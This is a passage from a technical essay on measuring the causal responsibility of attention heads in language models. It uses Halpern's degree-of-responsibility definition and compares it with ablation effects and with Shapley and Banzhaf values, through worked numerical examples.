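The mean depends on which texts it is taken over. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the votes may average to about zero, which gives the same result as zero ablation. If three quarters of the subjects are singular, the average vote is 0.5. Ablating all ten heads then lowers the lead only to 2.6, so no head is a cause and each has degree 0. If the mean were taken over singular subjects alone, ablation would change almost nothing, because the baseline would be nearly the same as the actual output.

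The definition also requires a yes-or-no outcome, so the researcher has to choose a threshold for the lead. Zero is natural for studying which token the model ranks higher. A researcher studying what keeps the lead large might use 4 or 6 instead. The table gives each head's degree for nine combinations of baseline and threshold.

| Baseline | Lead above 0 | Lead above 4 | Lead above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
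| Zero | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Output on "The managers" | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Mean vote of 0.5 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Every cell uses the same network and prompt. With a threshold just below 7.6, every head would have degree 1 under all three baselines, because any loss would be enough to change the outcome.

The strawberry experiment suggests that the choice of baseline matters this much in practice too. Lietzow and colleagues found that resampling a single head's output in Qwen-VL 7B flipped far more answers than zeroing it did, and the head had degree 1 in each of those flips.

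The heads' degrees of responsibility can also depend on whether the outcome is the model's top prediction or a comparison between two tokens. Suppose the logits are 10 for "is", 9.5 for "was" and 7 for "are", and that one head adds 2 to "is" while a second subtracts 2 from "are". If the outcome is that "is" has a higher logit than "are", zeroing either head alone doesn't change it, but zeroing both gives 8 against 9, so each head has degree 1/2. If the outcome is that "is" has the highest logit of all, zeroing the first head alone changes it, because "is" drops to 8, below "was", so that head has degree 1. The second head has degree 0, because zeroing it alone leaves "is" on top, and if the first head is also zeroed, "is" is already below "was".

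### More than two candidates

Adding a candidate can even make someone who voted against the winner a cause of the victory. Halpern credits this observation to Livengood's *Actual causation and simple voting scenarios* (2013). If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, only A's supporters are causes of the victory. But if a third candidate, C, is on the ballot and gets no votes, B's two supporters also become causes of A's victory under the original and updated definitions.

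The contingency is that eight of A's supporters switch to C, which makes the count 9–2–8. If one of B's supporters then also switches to C, A and C tie at 9. The contingency takes eight changes, so each of B's supporters has degree 1/9. Each of A's supporters has degree 1/8, because seven others can switch to B and still leave A ahead by 10–9. The measure therefore gives almost the same degree to A's supporters as to people who voted against A.

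Halpern's modified definition avoids this. A loses if eight of its supporters switch to B but keeps its majority if fewer do, so no minimal group that defeats A includes a supporter of B.

Zero ablation largely avoids this problem, even in a language model, where we might expect the choice among tens of thousands of tokens to make it worse. This is because a head with an output of zero resembles a voter who stays at home. Suppose 17 heads each add 1 to the logit of "is" and two each add 1 to the logit of "are". Zeroing an "are" head lowers the logit of "are" without raising any other. It therefore can't make "is" lose, whichever other heads are also zeroed, so the "are" head has degree 0.

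Real heads usually affect many logits at once. A head that raises the logit for "are" may also lower the one for "was", and zeroing it could let "was" overtake "is". The head would then count as a cause of the model choosing "is", which is reasonable because it was lowering the logit of a competing token.

Resampling can bring Livengood's problem back, since the head's output on another prompt may support a different token. Suppose the replacement comes from a prompt on which all 19 heads support "was". Resampling eight of the "is" heads gives logits of 9 for "is", 2 for "are" and 8 for "was". Resampling an "are" head as well ties "is" and "was" at 9 each, so each "are" head has degree 1/9. Each "is" head also has degree 1/9, because the replacement can move its support only to "was".

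The modified definition doesn't solve this version of the problem. Eight "is" heads and one "are" head now form a minimal flipping set, because switching the eight alone to "are" no longer defeats "is". Comparing only two tokens removes the third candidate, but a similar problem remains. A head that favors "are" by 1 on the actual prompt may favor it by 3 on the replacement prompt, so resampling it would lower the score of "is" relative to "are" and could make the head a cause. A mean baseline can have the same effect. Researchers who want opposing heads to have degree 0 should use zero ablation, or check that the baseline doesn't make those heads oppose the answer more strongly.

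### How finely to divide the network

Because k counts variables, the degree of responsibility depends on what counts as one variable. In the example with ten heads and a lead of 7.6, each head had degree 1/8 under zero ablation. Splitting one head into two halves that each add 0.5 gives each half degree 1/9, since seven whole heads and the other half must be ablated first. The nine undivided heads keep 1/8. Splitting all ten gives every half degree 1/16. Grouping the heads into two blocks of five gives each block degree 1/2, because ablating one block reduces the lead but ablating both eliminates it. If all ten form a single block, its degree is 1.

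Some interpretability researchers ablate whole layers, while others ablate attention heads, individual features or the connections between components. A head has an output at each token position, and a researcher can treat these outputs as one variable or as separate variables.

The degree also depends on which components are treated as variables. Suppose that, in the rest of the network, an MLP layer adds 6 to the lead and other parts subtract 8.4. If only the heads are variables, each head still has degree 1/8. If the MLP layer is also a variable, the tester can zero it along with one head, which leaves a lead of 0.6 and makes every remaining head pivotal. That takes two changes instead of seven, so each head's degree rises to 1/3.

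Chockler and Halpern's weighted formula solves the splitting problem when votes add. With each component weighted by its vote, a whole head has responsibility 1/(7 + 1) = 1/8 and each half has 0.5/(7.5 + 0.5) = 1/16, so the halves' responsibilities add up to the head's. But the formula requires knowing the votes, and if the heads respond to one another, there may be no fixed votes.

Adding intermediate variables can have a larger effect. In the dry forest, lightning and a dropped match each had degree 1/2 for the fire. Halpern adds a variable B that is 1 if the match drops and no lightning strikes, and changes the equation for the fire to FF = max(L, B). The forest burns in the same circumstances as before, but when lightning strikes and the match drops, lightning is now the only cause. The match therefore has degree 0, and lightning has degree 1 under Definition 3.2 because B can stay at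 its actual value of 0 while L changes. Halpern defends this result by arguing that including B shows an interest in whether the fire was due to lightning.

Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, resolves several supposed counterexamples to the definition of causality by adding variables to the model. He acknowledges the concern that so much freedom to choose variables makes causality somewhat unstable. A network reduces that freedom because the researcher is describing an existing computation and can include the quantities it computes, but the researcher still has to choose among them.

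### From one prompt to many

The degree of responsibility is defined for one model in one context, which for a language model means one prompt. A head may be pivotal after "The manager" and irrelevant after "The old managers of the shop". To describe its role in a task, a researcher can average over N prompts:

average degree = (1/N) Σᵢ dr((M, uᵢ), X = xᵢ, φᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the i-th prompt, xᵢ is the head's actual output on it, and φᵢ is the outcome for that prompt. This has the same form as Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, with probability 1/N for each prompt. The network is fixed, so only the context varies. The probabilities describe a dataset, so we don't have to attribute beliefs to the head.

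The result depends on which prompts are in the dataset, and an example from Chockler and Halpern shows how much selection can matter. Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises his neighbor Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Before Glenn falls ill, the spray has a 10% chance of making the difference. Once he has a cold, the chance that the spray made the difference is 1/3, which Chockler and Halpern take as Joe's degree of blame.

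A similar choice is whether to include prompts that the model gets wrong in the average. If the outcome is a correct answer, every head has degree 0 on those prompts, because an event that didn't happen has no causes. Suppose a model answers 60% of the prompts correctly and a head has degree 1/2 on each of the correct ones. Its average is 0.5 over the correct answers and 0.3 over all the prompts. Both averages are legitimate, but the second also depends on how often the model is correct.

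The average also hides differences between heads. A head that is pivotal on half the prompts and not a cause on the rest averages 1/2, the same as a head that always has exactly one substitute. The first pattern suggests specialization and the second suggests redundancy, so researchers should report the distribution of the degrees as well as their mean.

### Is there a right model?

Halpern welcomes this dependence because it moves disagreements about causes to "the right arena", the choice of model. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, give the example of a serious traffic accident. An engineer might blame the road's design, an educator might blame poor driver training, and a sociologist might point to the pub where the driver got drunk. All three answers are reasonable, but they require models with different variables.

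According to Halpern and Hitchcock, the choice of variables is partly subjective but still needs a justification. A lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident, for example, must be able to defend the model behind the argument. Once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and in principle people can check them.

The equations for a network are easier to check than those in almost any other field, because a researcher can intervene on the network and rerun it. Many disagreements about an attention head's degree of responsibility come from using baselines that test different things. One baseline tests what happens without the head's contribution, while another tests what happens if the head receives information about a plural subject, so we shouldn't expect them to give the same degree.

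The defense is less convincing if the degree is supposed to be a measurement. A court hears both lawyers, but someone who reads that a head has degree 1/8 will probably take that as a fact about the head. That reading would be justified only if the model that gives 1/8 were better justified than the alternatives that give 0 or 1. Halpern and Pearl concede in a shorter version of their paper, *Causes and Explanations* (2013), that they have no general theory of how to choose the variables.

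McDonald raises the same issue in philosophy. *Essential Structure for Causal Models* observes that most work has focused on how to read causes off a suitable model, and less on what makes a model suitable. McDonald also argues that people with realist sympathies have reason to resist the standard solution, which adds a normative element to the account of causation. Researchers who want to measure what a head does are in a similar position, since they presumably don't want the answer to depend on anyone's norms.

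Interpretability researchers could make their results comparable by agreeing on a baseline, an outcome and a unit of analysis, much as chemists report boiling points at a standard pressure. The agreement would not show that these choices were the best ones for finding out what a network does.

Even the ranking of heads can depend on the ablation baseline. Suppose "is" leads by 1.5, one head adds 3 to the lead and another adds 1, and their mean contributions are 2.8 and −1. Under zero ablation, removing the first head flips the answer, so it has degree 1. The second head has degree 0 because removing it doesn't flip the answer alone and is never needed to flip it. Under mean ablation, the lead falls by 0.2 for the first head and 2 for the second, so the two degrees are reversed. Researchers comparing heads by degree should therefore test more than one reasonable baseline and place more weight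 on rankings that hold across them.

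## What does the measure say about heads that add their votes, and how does that differ from ablation effects?

Voters cast their ballots independently, so a voter's degree of responsibility for a result depends only on how everyone voted. Attention heads resemble voters if each head adds a fixed amount to the logit difference and ablating one does not change what the other components do. The degree of responsibility then reduces to a short formula that is easy to compare with ablation effects.

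### The voting formula

Suppose each head has two possible values, its actual output and a baseline. Let head i's vote, w_i, be the drop in the logit difference when the head is set to its baseline, and let T be the sum of all the votes. The outcome holds as long as the remaining votes add up to at least q. The threshold q accounts for what the rest of the network contributes. If the rest lowers the logit difference by 2.4, the heads must add at least 2.4 to keep the right token from falling behind, so q = 2.4. The margin is m = T − q. Assume for now that no vote is negative.

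Ablating a set S of other heads removes w(S), the sum of their votes. Head i is then pivotal if the outcome survives the loss of S but not the loss of S and i together:

T − w(S) ≥ q and T − w(S) − w_i < q

Rearranging gives

m − w_i < w(S) ≤ m

The number k is the size of the smallest set S that satisfies this condition, and the degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 0 if no set satisfies it. Part (b) of AC2 adds no further requirement, because the heads outside S keep their actual values.

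In other words, the votes of the ablated heads must add up to a number in a window that ends at the margin and is as wide as head i's vote. The larger that vote is, the wider the window, and the more combinations of other heads have totals that fall in it.

If n heads each have a vote of 1 and q is a whole number, the only sets that work have exactly n − q members, so every head has degree 1/(n − q + 1), the same formula as for the election. If every vote has the same size v, then k is m/v rounded down.

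Suppose instead that the votes are unequal, with five heads contributing 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1, so that T = 9, and let q = 5. No single ablation flips the outcome, since removing even the largest vote leaves exactly 5. The ablation effects on the score are 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1, but every head has degree 1/2. The head with vote 4 becomes pivotal once any other head is removed, because the total is then between 5 and 8, and removing 4 more leaves at most 4. Each of the others becomes pivotal once the head with vote 4 is removed, because the total is then exactly 5. A head that supplies almost half of the total therefore has the same degree as one that supplies a ninth of it.

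If four heads have votes 3, 3, 2 and 1, again with T = 9 and q = 5, the first three have degree 1/2. The last has an ablation effect of 1, the same as three of the heads in the previous example, but its degree is 0. It would be pivotal only if the ablated heads' votes added up to exactly 4, and the other three heads can only produce sums of 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8. The last head therefore adds to the score but isn't a cause of the outcome.

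A small change in the threshold can change these values a lot. If q rises from 5 to 5.1 in the four-head example, the last head's degree goes from 0 to 1/2, because removing a head with vote 3 leaves a total of 6, and removing the last head as well leaves 5, which is now below the threshold. In the five-head example, the same change makes the head with vote 4 pivotal and lowers the other four from 1/2 to 1/3. The ablation effects stay the same in both examples. Votes in a real network are rarely whole numbers, so exact ties like these are unlikely, but a head's degree can still depend on whether a particular sum falls just inside or just outside the window.

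### Flipping sets

For heads whose votes add, a head's degree of responsibility can be described without contingencies, as 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal flipping set that contains the head.

To see why, let S be a smallest contingency for head i, with k members, and let F consist of S and i. Ablating all of F flips the outcome. Ablating only heads in S does not, because ablating all of S doesn't and removing fewer votes leaves a higher total. Ablating i with only some of S doesn't flip it either, because if it did, those members of S would form a smaller contingency. So F is a minimal flipping set with k + 1 members. Now take any minimal flipping set that contains i. Its other members flip the outcome with i but not without it, so they form a contingency for i and number at least k. The smallest minimal flipping set containing i therefore has k + 1 members.

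The five-head example has five minimal flipping sets. Four consist of the head with vote 4 and one other head, and the fifth contains the four smaller heads, whose votes add up to 5. The head with vote 4 therefore belongs to four sets, while each head with vote 1 belongs to two. The degree does not reflect this difference because it depends only on the smallest set containing each head. The Shapley and Banzhaf values, which average over many subsets, do differ between these heads.

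When there is nothing to freeze, the causes under Halpern's modified definition are also the minimal flipping sets. The two versions of the degree are therefore equal for pure voting.

A head that opposes the outcome has a negative vote and degree 0, but it can affect the degree of other heads. Suppose three heads have votes 3, 1 and −1, and the outcome needs a total of at least 1. If a researcher ablates the first and third heads, the total is exactly 1, and the head with vote 1 becomes pivotal. Definition 3.2 therefore gives that head degree 1/3. Yet it belongs to no minimal flipping set, because ablating only the head with vote 3 flips the outcome.

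The updated part (b), which must also hold when the tester moves only part of the contingency, changes the result here. It fails when the tester ablates the head with vote 3 without its opponent, so the head with vote 1 is not a cause and has degree 0. With the updated condition, the flipping-set result holds for votes of any sign, because no part of an allowed contingency can flip the outcome on its own. That version is the better choice for researchers who expect opposing heads.

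### How many failures can the system survive?

Chockler and Halpern suggest that the degree can also measure fault tolerance, or how many components can fail without changing the outcome. In their example, a system meets its specification if some condition holds in at least one state. If the condition holds in three states, each of those states has degree 1/3, and they note that the system survives two simultaneous failures.

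The example works because all three states have the same degree. When degrees differ, a single component's degree is not a reliable guide. With votes 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and q = 5.1, four of the five heads have degree 1/3, but losing only the head with vote 4 flips the outcome.

When heads only add their votes, the highest degree in the system correctly measures how many failures the outcome can survive in the worst case. If the smallest flipping set has f members, each of them has degree 1/f and no head has a higher degree. The outcome survives any f − 1 failures, but some combination of f failures flips it. With q = 5, the highest degree is 1/2, so the outcome survives any one failure, but it also survives the loss of three heads if their votes are 2, 1 and 1.

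The result also clarifies the strawberry experiment of Lietzow and colleagues, who zeroed 21 heads together in a vision-language model. For an answer that flipped when they zeroed the whole group but not when they zeroed any one head, the smallest set of heads in the group that flips it has between 2 and 21 members. If the heads add their votes, the highest degree of responsibility in the group is between 1/21 and 1/2. Narrowing that range would take experiments on smaller groups.

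### Vote size and distance from the threshold

An ablation effect measures the size of a head's vote, while the degree of responsibility measures how far the head is from being pivotal. That distance depends largely on how far the total vote was from the threshold. In the table, the votes stay at 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 and only the threshold changes, so the ablation effects are the same in every row.

| Threshold q | Margin | Head with vote 4 | Head with vote 2 | Each head with vote 1 | Failures survived |
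|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3 |

The highest degree never rises as the margin grows, but an individual head's degree can. The degree of the head with vote 2 rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when the margin increases from 3 to 4. At a margin of 3, the largest head is pivotal by itself, so it can't be part of any other head's contingency, and the contingency for the head with vote 2 must consist of two smaller heads. At a margin of 4, ablating the largest head doesn't change the outcome, but it makes every other head pivotal. The increase does not mean that the head with vote 2 has become more important.

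In real networks, margins can be much larger than single votes. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, the study of sign errors, Phi-4 spreads the choice of sign over about 15 layers and favors the sign it writes by a median of 17.8 logits. If a layer contributed 1.5 logits to such a lead, it would become pivotal only after eleven others like it were removed, so its degree of responsibility would be 1/12. With a lead of 1 logit, the same layer would have degree 1, although its ablation effect would be 1.5 logits in both cases.

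On any single prompt, though, if the votes simply add, the degree of responsibility can tie heads that have different ablation effects but can't reverse their order. Suppose head A's vote is at least as large as head B's, and take the smallest minimal flipping set that contains B. If A is also in that set, A's degree is at least as high as B's. If it isn't, replacing B with A gives a set that removes at least as many votes, so it still flips the outcome. The other members couldn't flip it without B, so any minimal flipping set inside the new set must include A. A therefore belongs to a minimal flipping set no larger than B's, and its degree is again at least as high.

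Degree of responsibility and ablation effect can rank heads differently when averaged over prompts. Suppose head A adds 3 to the lead on one prompt and nothing on another, while head B adds nothing on the first and 1 on the second. On the first prompt the lead is 10.5 and eight other heads add 1 each, so the answer flips only if all nine supporting heads are removed, and A has degree 1/9. On the second prompt the lead is 0.5, so B has degree 1. A's average ablation effect is 1.5 and B's is 0.5, but A's average degree is 1/18 and B's is 1/2. Averaging degrees gives more weight to prompts on which the model nearly changed its answer, which helps identify the heads that determine the answer in close cases but is misleading about which heads add the most to the lead on average.

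Chockler and Halpern's weighted formula comes close to combining the two measures. If each head's weight is its vote, the formula divides the head's vote by the smallest total, including its own vote, that makes it pivotal. In the original five-head example, with q = 5, that total is 5 for every head, and the weighted degrees are 4/5, 2/5 and 1/5. The total always exceeds the margin. When there are many small votes to combine, it is only slightly larger, so the weighted degree of a head that isn't pivotal is roughly its ablation effect divided by the margin.

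This ratio is much easier to obtain than the degree, since it requires one ablation and the original score. It also distinguishes a half-logit drop when the lead is 0.6 from the same drop when the lead is 6. It doesn't identify heads like the last one in the four-head example, which has a ratio of 1/4 although no contingency makes it pivotal. But that head's degree was no longer 0 when the threshold moved by 0.1, so a researcher loses little by ignoring this discrepancy.

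### The final rescaling

A transformer rescales the residual stream just before the unembedding matrix converts it into logits. In the version called LayerNorm, the network subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. The lead of one token over another is then

lead = D/s + c

where D is the sum of the raw votes, s is a positive scale that depends on the whole vector, and c is a constant that comes from the bias. (The subtraction of the mean and the gain are linear, so they can go into the raw votes.) Many recent models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which has no bias, so that c = 0.

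Ablating a head changes both D and s. Suppose D = 6, s = 2 and c = 0, which gives a lead of 3. A head with a raw vote of 2 would account for 1 logit at the original scale. If removing it also shrinks s to 1.6, the lead becomes 4/1.6 = 2.5, so the measured effect is only 0.5. Another head might have no vote but write a long vector in an unrelated direction. If removing it shrinks s to 1.5, the lead rises to 6/1.5 = 4, so the head appears to have opposed the answer.

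The degree of responsibility avoids this distortion when c = 0 and the outcome is that one token has a higher logit than another. Since s is positive, D/s has the same sign as D, so only the sum of the raw votes determines whether the answer flips. The head with the unrelated vector correctly gets degree 0. This is an advantage over the ablation effect, but a researcher can also get it by reading off the raw votes directly.

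A bias weakens the result, because the answer then flips when D falls below −c·s, a threshold that depends on the scale s. A head without a vote could become pivotal if removing it changed s enough. The threshold also depends on s, even without a bias, if the researcher asks whether the lead exceeds 4 logits, because the condition is then D > 4s. Earlier layers also rescale their inputs, so an ablation can change what later components receive.

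Researchers should also measure votes in logits rather than probabilities, because the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, isn't linear. *TPA* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported statements in answers based on retrieved documents, notes that head outputs add up exactly in the model's hidden state, but that the changes in probability they produce one at a time do not.

### Evidence from factual recall

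A logit difference can always be written as a sum of votes. The voting formula also requires the remaining votes to stay the same after an ablation, which is harder to establish.

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) made an early case that components add their contributions to an answer. It measured how much each component of Pythia-2.8b directly raised various answers to prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads attend mostly to the subject and raise facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome", regardless of the question. One head raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about his country. Other heads attend mostly to the question and raise many possible answers, such as "Italy" and "Spain", with little regard to the subject. A third group of heads does both, and the MLP layers also raise many candidate answers. The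 model answers "Italy" because all of these components raise it, although most of them would do poorly at the task alone.

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this with a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. For the number 12, the total is 0.5, and losing either circuit makes it −0.5. Both circuits are therefore pivotal and have degree 1, so their votes add without any redundancy. Evidence that components add is not enough to show that the outcome is overdetermined, because that depends on the margin.

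Their findings also show how much a vote depends on the comparison. A head that raises all countries about equally has almost no vote on whether "Italy" beats "Spain", but may have a large one on whether "Italy" beats "Rome". *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a similar division of labor in a tiny one-layer, two-head network that has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. The first head mainly raises both names, and the heads' contributions roughly cancel for the wrong name but add up for the right one. The first head therefore has almost no vote on whether the right name beats the wrong one.

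Most of the 2024 evidence consists of direct contributions, so it supports the additive split better than it supports fixed votes.

### Heads that oppose an answer

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied heads that push in opposite directions. They prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model preferred the false word from the prompt to the true one in 96% of 10,000 cases. The true word gained mainly from heads that lowered the false word's score, and less from heads that raised its own. The heads that lowered the false word's score have degree 0 when the false word wins, because they opposed that outcome, but may have a high degree in the few cases where the true word wins, because they supported it. An average over all prompts would hide this difference, because the outcome varies between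 prompts.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) later replaced the false word in the prompt with the true one and found that the same heads then lowered the true word's score. The heads seem to work against copying, whether the copied word is true or false. The effect also varied across subject areas. A head's vote can reverse from one prompt to another, so its degree of responsibility describes its role only on particular prompts.

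*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B after correcting the dataset. GPT-2 had predicted the true word for only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts without the false statement. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, heads were much less specialized. One head still contributed heavily to the false word, but several shared the support for the true word. We expect lower degrees of responsibility where many small votes support an answer, unless the margin shrinks too.

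Votes against an output can also produce overdetermination. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examined a transformer that places digits in a Sudoku grid. Individual heads lower the logits of digits already present in their own part of the grid. Replacing one such head's output with its mean changed the targeted logits by 1.43, compared with −0.17 in a control. For another head, the figures were 1.69 and −0.22. A cell's row and column may both rule out the same digit, so that two heads vote against it. If either vote alone would keep the digit from winning, each head has degree of responsibility 1/2 for the digit's exclusion.

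### Evidence from in-context learning

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most detailed recent numbers. Each prompt contains a dozen sentences, each followed by one of two invented labels such as "foo" or "bar", and the model has to label a new sentence. The margin is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, measured in nats. For one-token labels this equals the logit difference, and 1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In Qwen3-4B, the sum of all direct contributions, divided by the final scale, matched the model's margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats.

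No single head mattered much. Gao and Gao use the term "readers" for heads that look up the label of similar examples. Ablating any one reader worsened performance by at most 0.09 nats. Ablating 20 readers together worsened it by 0.74 nats, while ablating 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. No head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats must come from at least seven heads.

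The same arithmetic limits the degree of responsibility. If direct contributions were fixed votes, removing six heads could reduce the margin by at most 1.2 nats, so every flipping set would contain at least seven heads. No head could have a degree above 1/7 on a prompt with that margin. A researcher can calculate this limit from the largest vote and the margin, without searching through combinations of heads.

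Gao and Gao tested a prediction based on this reasoning, that ablating the seven largest direct contributors in the last layers would remove 0.3 to 0.5 nats from an average margin of 0.68. The ablation removed 0.16 nats, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.56 to a gain of 0.24. They call this weak support, which is fair because the interval includes zero.

Other results show why direct contributions are poor substitutes for votes. Attention in the layers where most readers are contributed only 0.14 nats of the 0.68 directly. To measure the readers' total influence, Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of 20 readers with those from a prompt that differed only in that one example's sentence came from the opposite class. This lowered the margin by 1.08 nats for one set of labels. When they also held the inputs to the late attention heads and MLP layers at their original values, the drop was only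 0.39 nats, so nearly two thirds of the readers' influence passed through later components. A voting model based on direct contributions would attribute most of the influence to those later components and too little to the readers.

The readers aren't interchangeable either. If they differed only in the size of their votes, multiplying a few votes by a large enough number could make up for removing the rest. Gao and Gao ablated 17 of the 20 readers, which raised the loss by 0.89 nats for rare-word labels and 0.50 for symbols. Multiplying the outputs of the remaining three by four recovered 0.43 nats for the labels but only 0.06 for the symbols, and multiplying by eight made things worse. They conclude that the other heads carry information that those three lack.

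About two dozen heads in Qwen3-4B work against whichever label came last in the prompt. Ablating them together raised the margin by 1.39 nats. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating a similar group raised it by 1.90, although no single head in the tested layers moved the margin by more than 0.12 and 271 of the 288 heads moved it by no more than 0.03. Individual effects could add up to 1.90 only if nearly all of the other 17 heads belonged to the group and had effects close to 0.12. The group's joint effect is therefore probably larger than the sum of its heads' individual effects, but the 95% interval of 1.12 to 2.67 does not rule out simple addition.

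### Testing for addition directly

A direct test of whether two heads only add their votes compares the effect of ablating them together with the sum of their separate effects. If they do, the two numbers should be equal, apart from the effect of the final rescaling. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ran this test on all 15 pairs of six important heads in a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Pairs that combined a head in the first layer with one from a cluster in the next were approximately additive, but some pairs within the same layer were far from additive. Zeroing two heads in the first layer together lowered the logit difference by 0.73, while zeroing them separately lowered it by a total of 2.24. For a pair in the next layer, the corresponding figures were 0.74 and 2.24.

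The paper describes these pairs as redundant because the joint loss is smaller than the sum of the individual losses, the reverse of the pattern in the two-head toy transformer. If the individual losses add up to 2.24, at least one head has a loss of 1.12 or more, so zeroing both heads did less damage than zeroing that head alone. Ablating the other head must have undone part of that damage. No assignment of fixed votes can produce this, and a degree of responsibility calculated from the single effects would be wrong for such a pair.

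*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* helps show where fixed votes are plausible. Some layers in Qwen-2.5-72B push toward a minus sign whichever sign the model is writing, so it is plausible to treat their votes as fixed. When the model correctly writes a plus, another layer outvotes them. A late layer in Llama-3.3-70B instead adds to the lead of whichever sign the model is writing, by an average of about 3 logits on determinant errors where the model wrote a plus. If that layer takes its direction from what earlier layers wrote, ablating enough of them could shrink or reverse its vote. The answer would then flip after fewer ablations than the voting formula predicts, and the earlier layers' true degrees of responsibility would be higher than the ones calculated from their votes.

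## How does it differ from Shapley and Banzhaf values?

The Shapley and Banzhaf values, two older measures of influence from game theory, are averages over many combinations of voters, while the degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest contingency. For example, five heads with votes 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 5 all have degree of responsibility 1/2, although the first supplies almost half of the total. Both older measures distinguish the first head from the rest. Lloyd Shapley published his in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. John Banzhaf, a lawyer, used his in the 1960s to argue that a voter's power is not proportional to the number of votes the voter controls.

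### The two formulas

Let n be the number of heads, let S be a set of heads that are switched on, and let v(S) be the result when all the other heads are ablated. For a yes-or-no outcome, v(S) is 1 if the outcome still occurs and 0 if it does not. Head i's marginal contribution to S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value is a weighted sum of these contributions over every set S that leaves out i:

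φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

To see where the weights come from, imagine switching the heads on one at a time in a random order. The weight of S is the probability that exactly the heads in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore i's average contribution over all n! orders. The Banzhaf value gives every set the same weight instead:

β_i = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

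Five heads have 120 possible orders. The head with vote 4 completes the required total of 5 whenever it comes second, third or fourth, because the heads before it then supply between 1 and 4 votes. If it comes first, it reaches only 4, and if it comes last, the others have already reached 5. It is therefore pivotal in 72 orders, and its Shapley value is 72/120 = 0.6. The head in second place is pivotal in the 24 orders where the head with vote 4 comes first, and the head in fourth place is pivotal in the 24 orders where it comes last. Each smaller head is therefore pivotal in 6 + 6 = 12 orders and has a Shapley value of 12/120 = 0.1.

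A head's Banzhaf value is the fraction of the 16 sets of other heads for which it is pivotal. The head with vote 4 is pivotal for all of them except the empty set and the full set, so its value is 14/16 = 0.875. Each smaller head is pivotal for two sets, the one with only the head with vote 4 and the one with only the other three small heads, so its value is 2/16 = 0.125. The head with vote 2 gets no more than the heads with vote 1 under any of the three measures, because its extra vote never makes a difference.

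Sorting the same 16 sets by the number of other heads ablated shows how the measures are related.

| Other heads ablated | Number of sets | Sets for which the head with vote 4 is pivotal | Sets for which a given smaller head is pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The degree of responsibility depends only on the first row in which a head is pivotal for any set. For all five heads this is the row with one ablation, so k = 1 and the degree is 1/2, even though the head with vote 4 is pivotal for all four sets in that row and each of the others for only one. The Banzhaf value is the total of a head's column divided by 16. The Shapley value is the average over the five rows of the fraction of sets for which the head is pivotal, which is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/5 for the head with vote 4 and (0 + 1/4 + 0 + 1/4 + 0)/5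 for each of the others.

Each approach has a drawback. In a group of 100 heads, a head that becomes pivotal after the loss of one particular head has degree 1/2, and so does a head that becomes pivotal after the loss of any one of the other 99. An average distinguishes the two heads. But the Shapley value gives as much weight to the case in which every other head is missing as to the case in which none is. In a large network, much of the average comes from versions that hardly work, and these are weak evidence of how the intact network reached its answer.

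### Where the measures agree

If no head has a negative vote, all three measures are zero for the same heads. Switching a head on can never undo the outcome in this case, so every marginal contribution is 0 or 1. The Shapley and Banzhaf values average these contributions with a positive weight on every set, so they are zero only if the head is never pivotal, in which case its degree of responsibility is also 0. In the example with votes 3, 3, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 5, all three measures are zero for the last head.

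This agreement does not hold when there are opposing heads. With votes 3, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1, the Shapley values are 5/6, 1/3 and −1/6. The third head's negative value correctly identifies it as an opponent, but its degree of responsibility is 0, the same as for a head that does nothing. The head with vote 1 has a positive Shapley value because it is pivotal when both other heads are off, but its degree of responsibility is 0 under the updated part (b) of the definition of cause.

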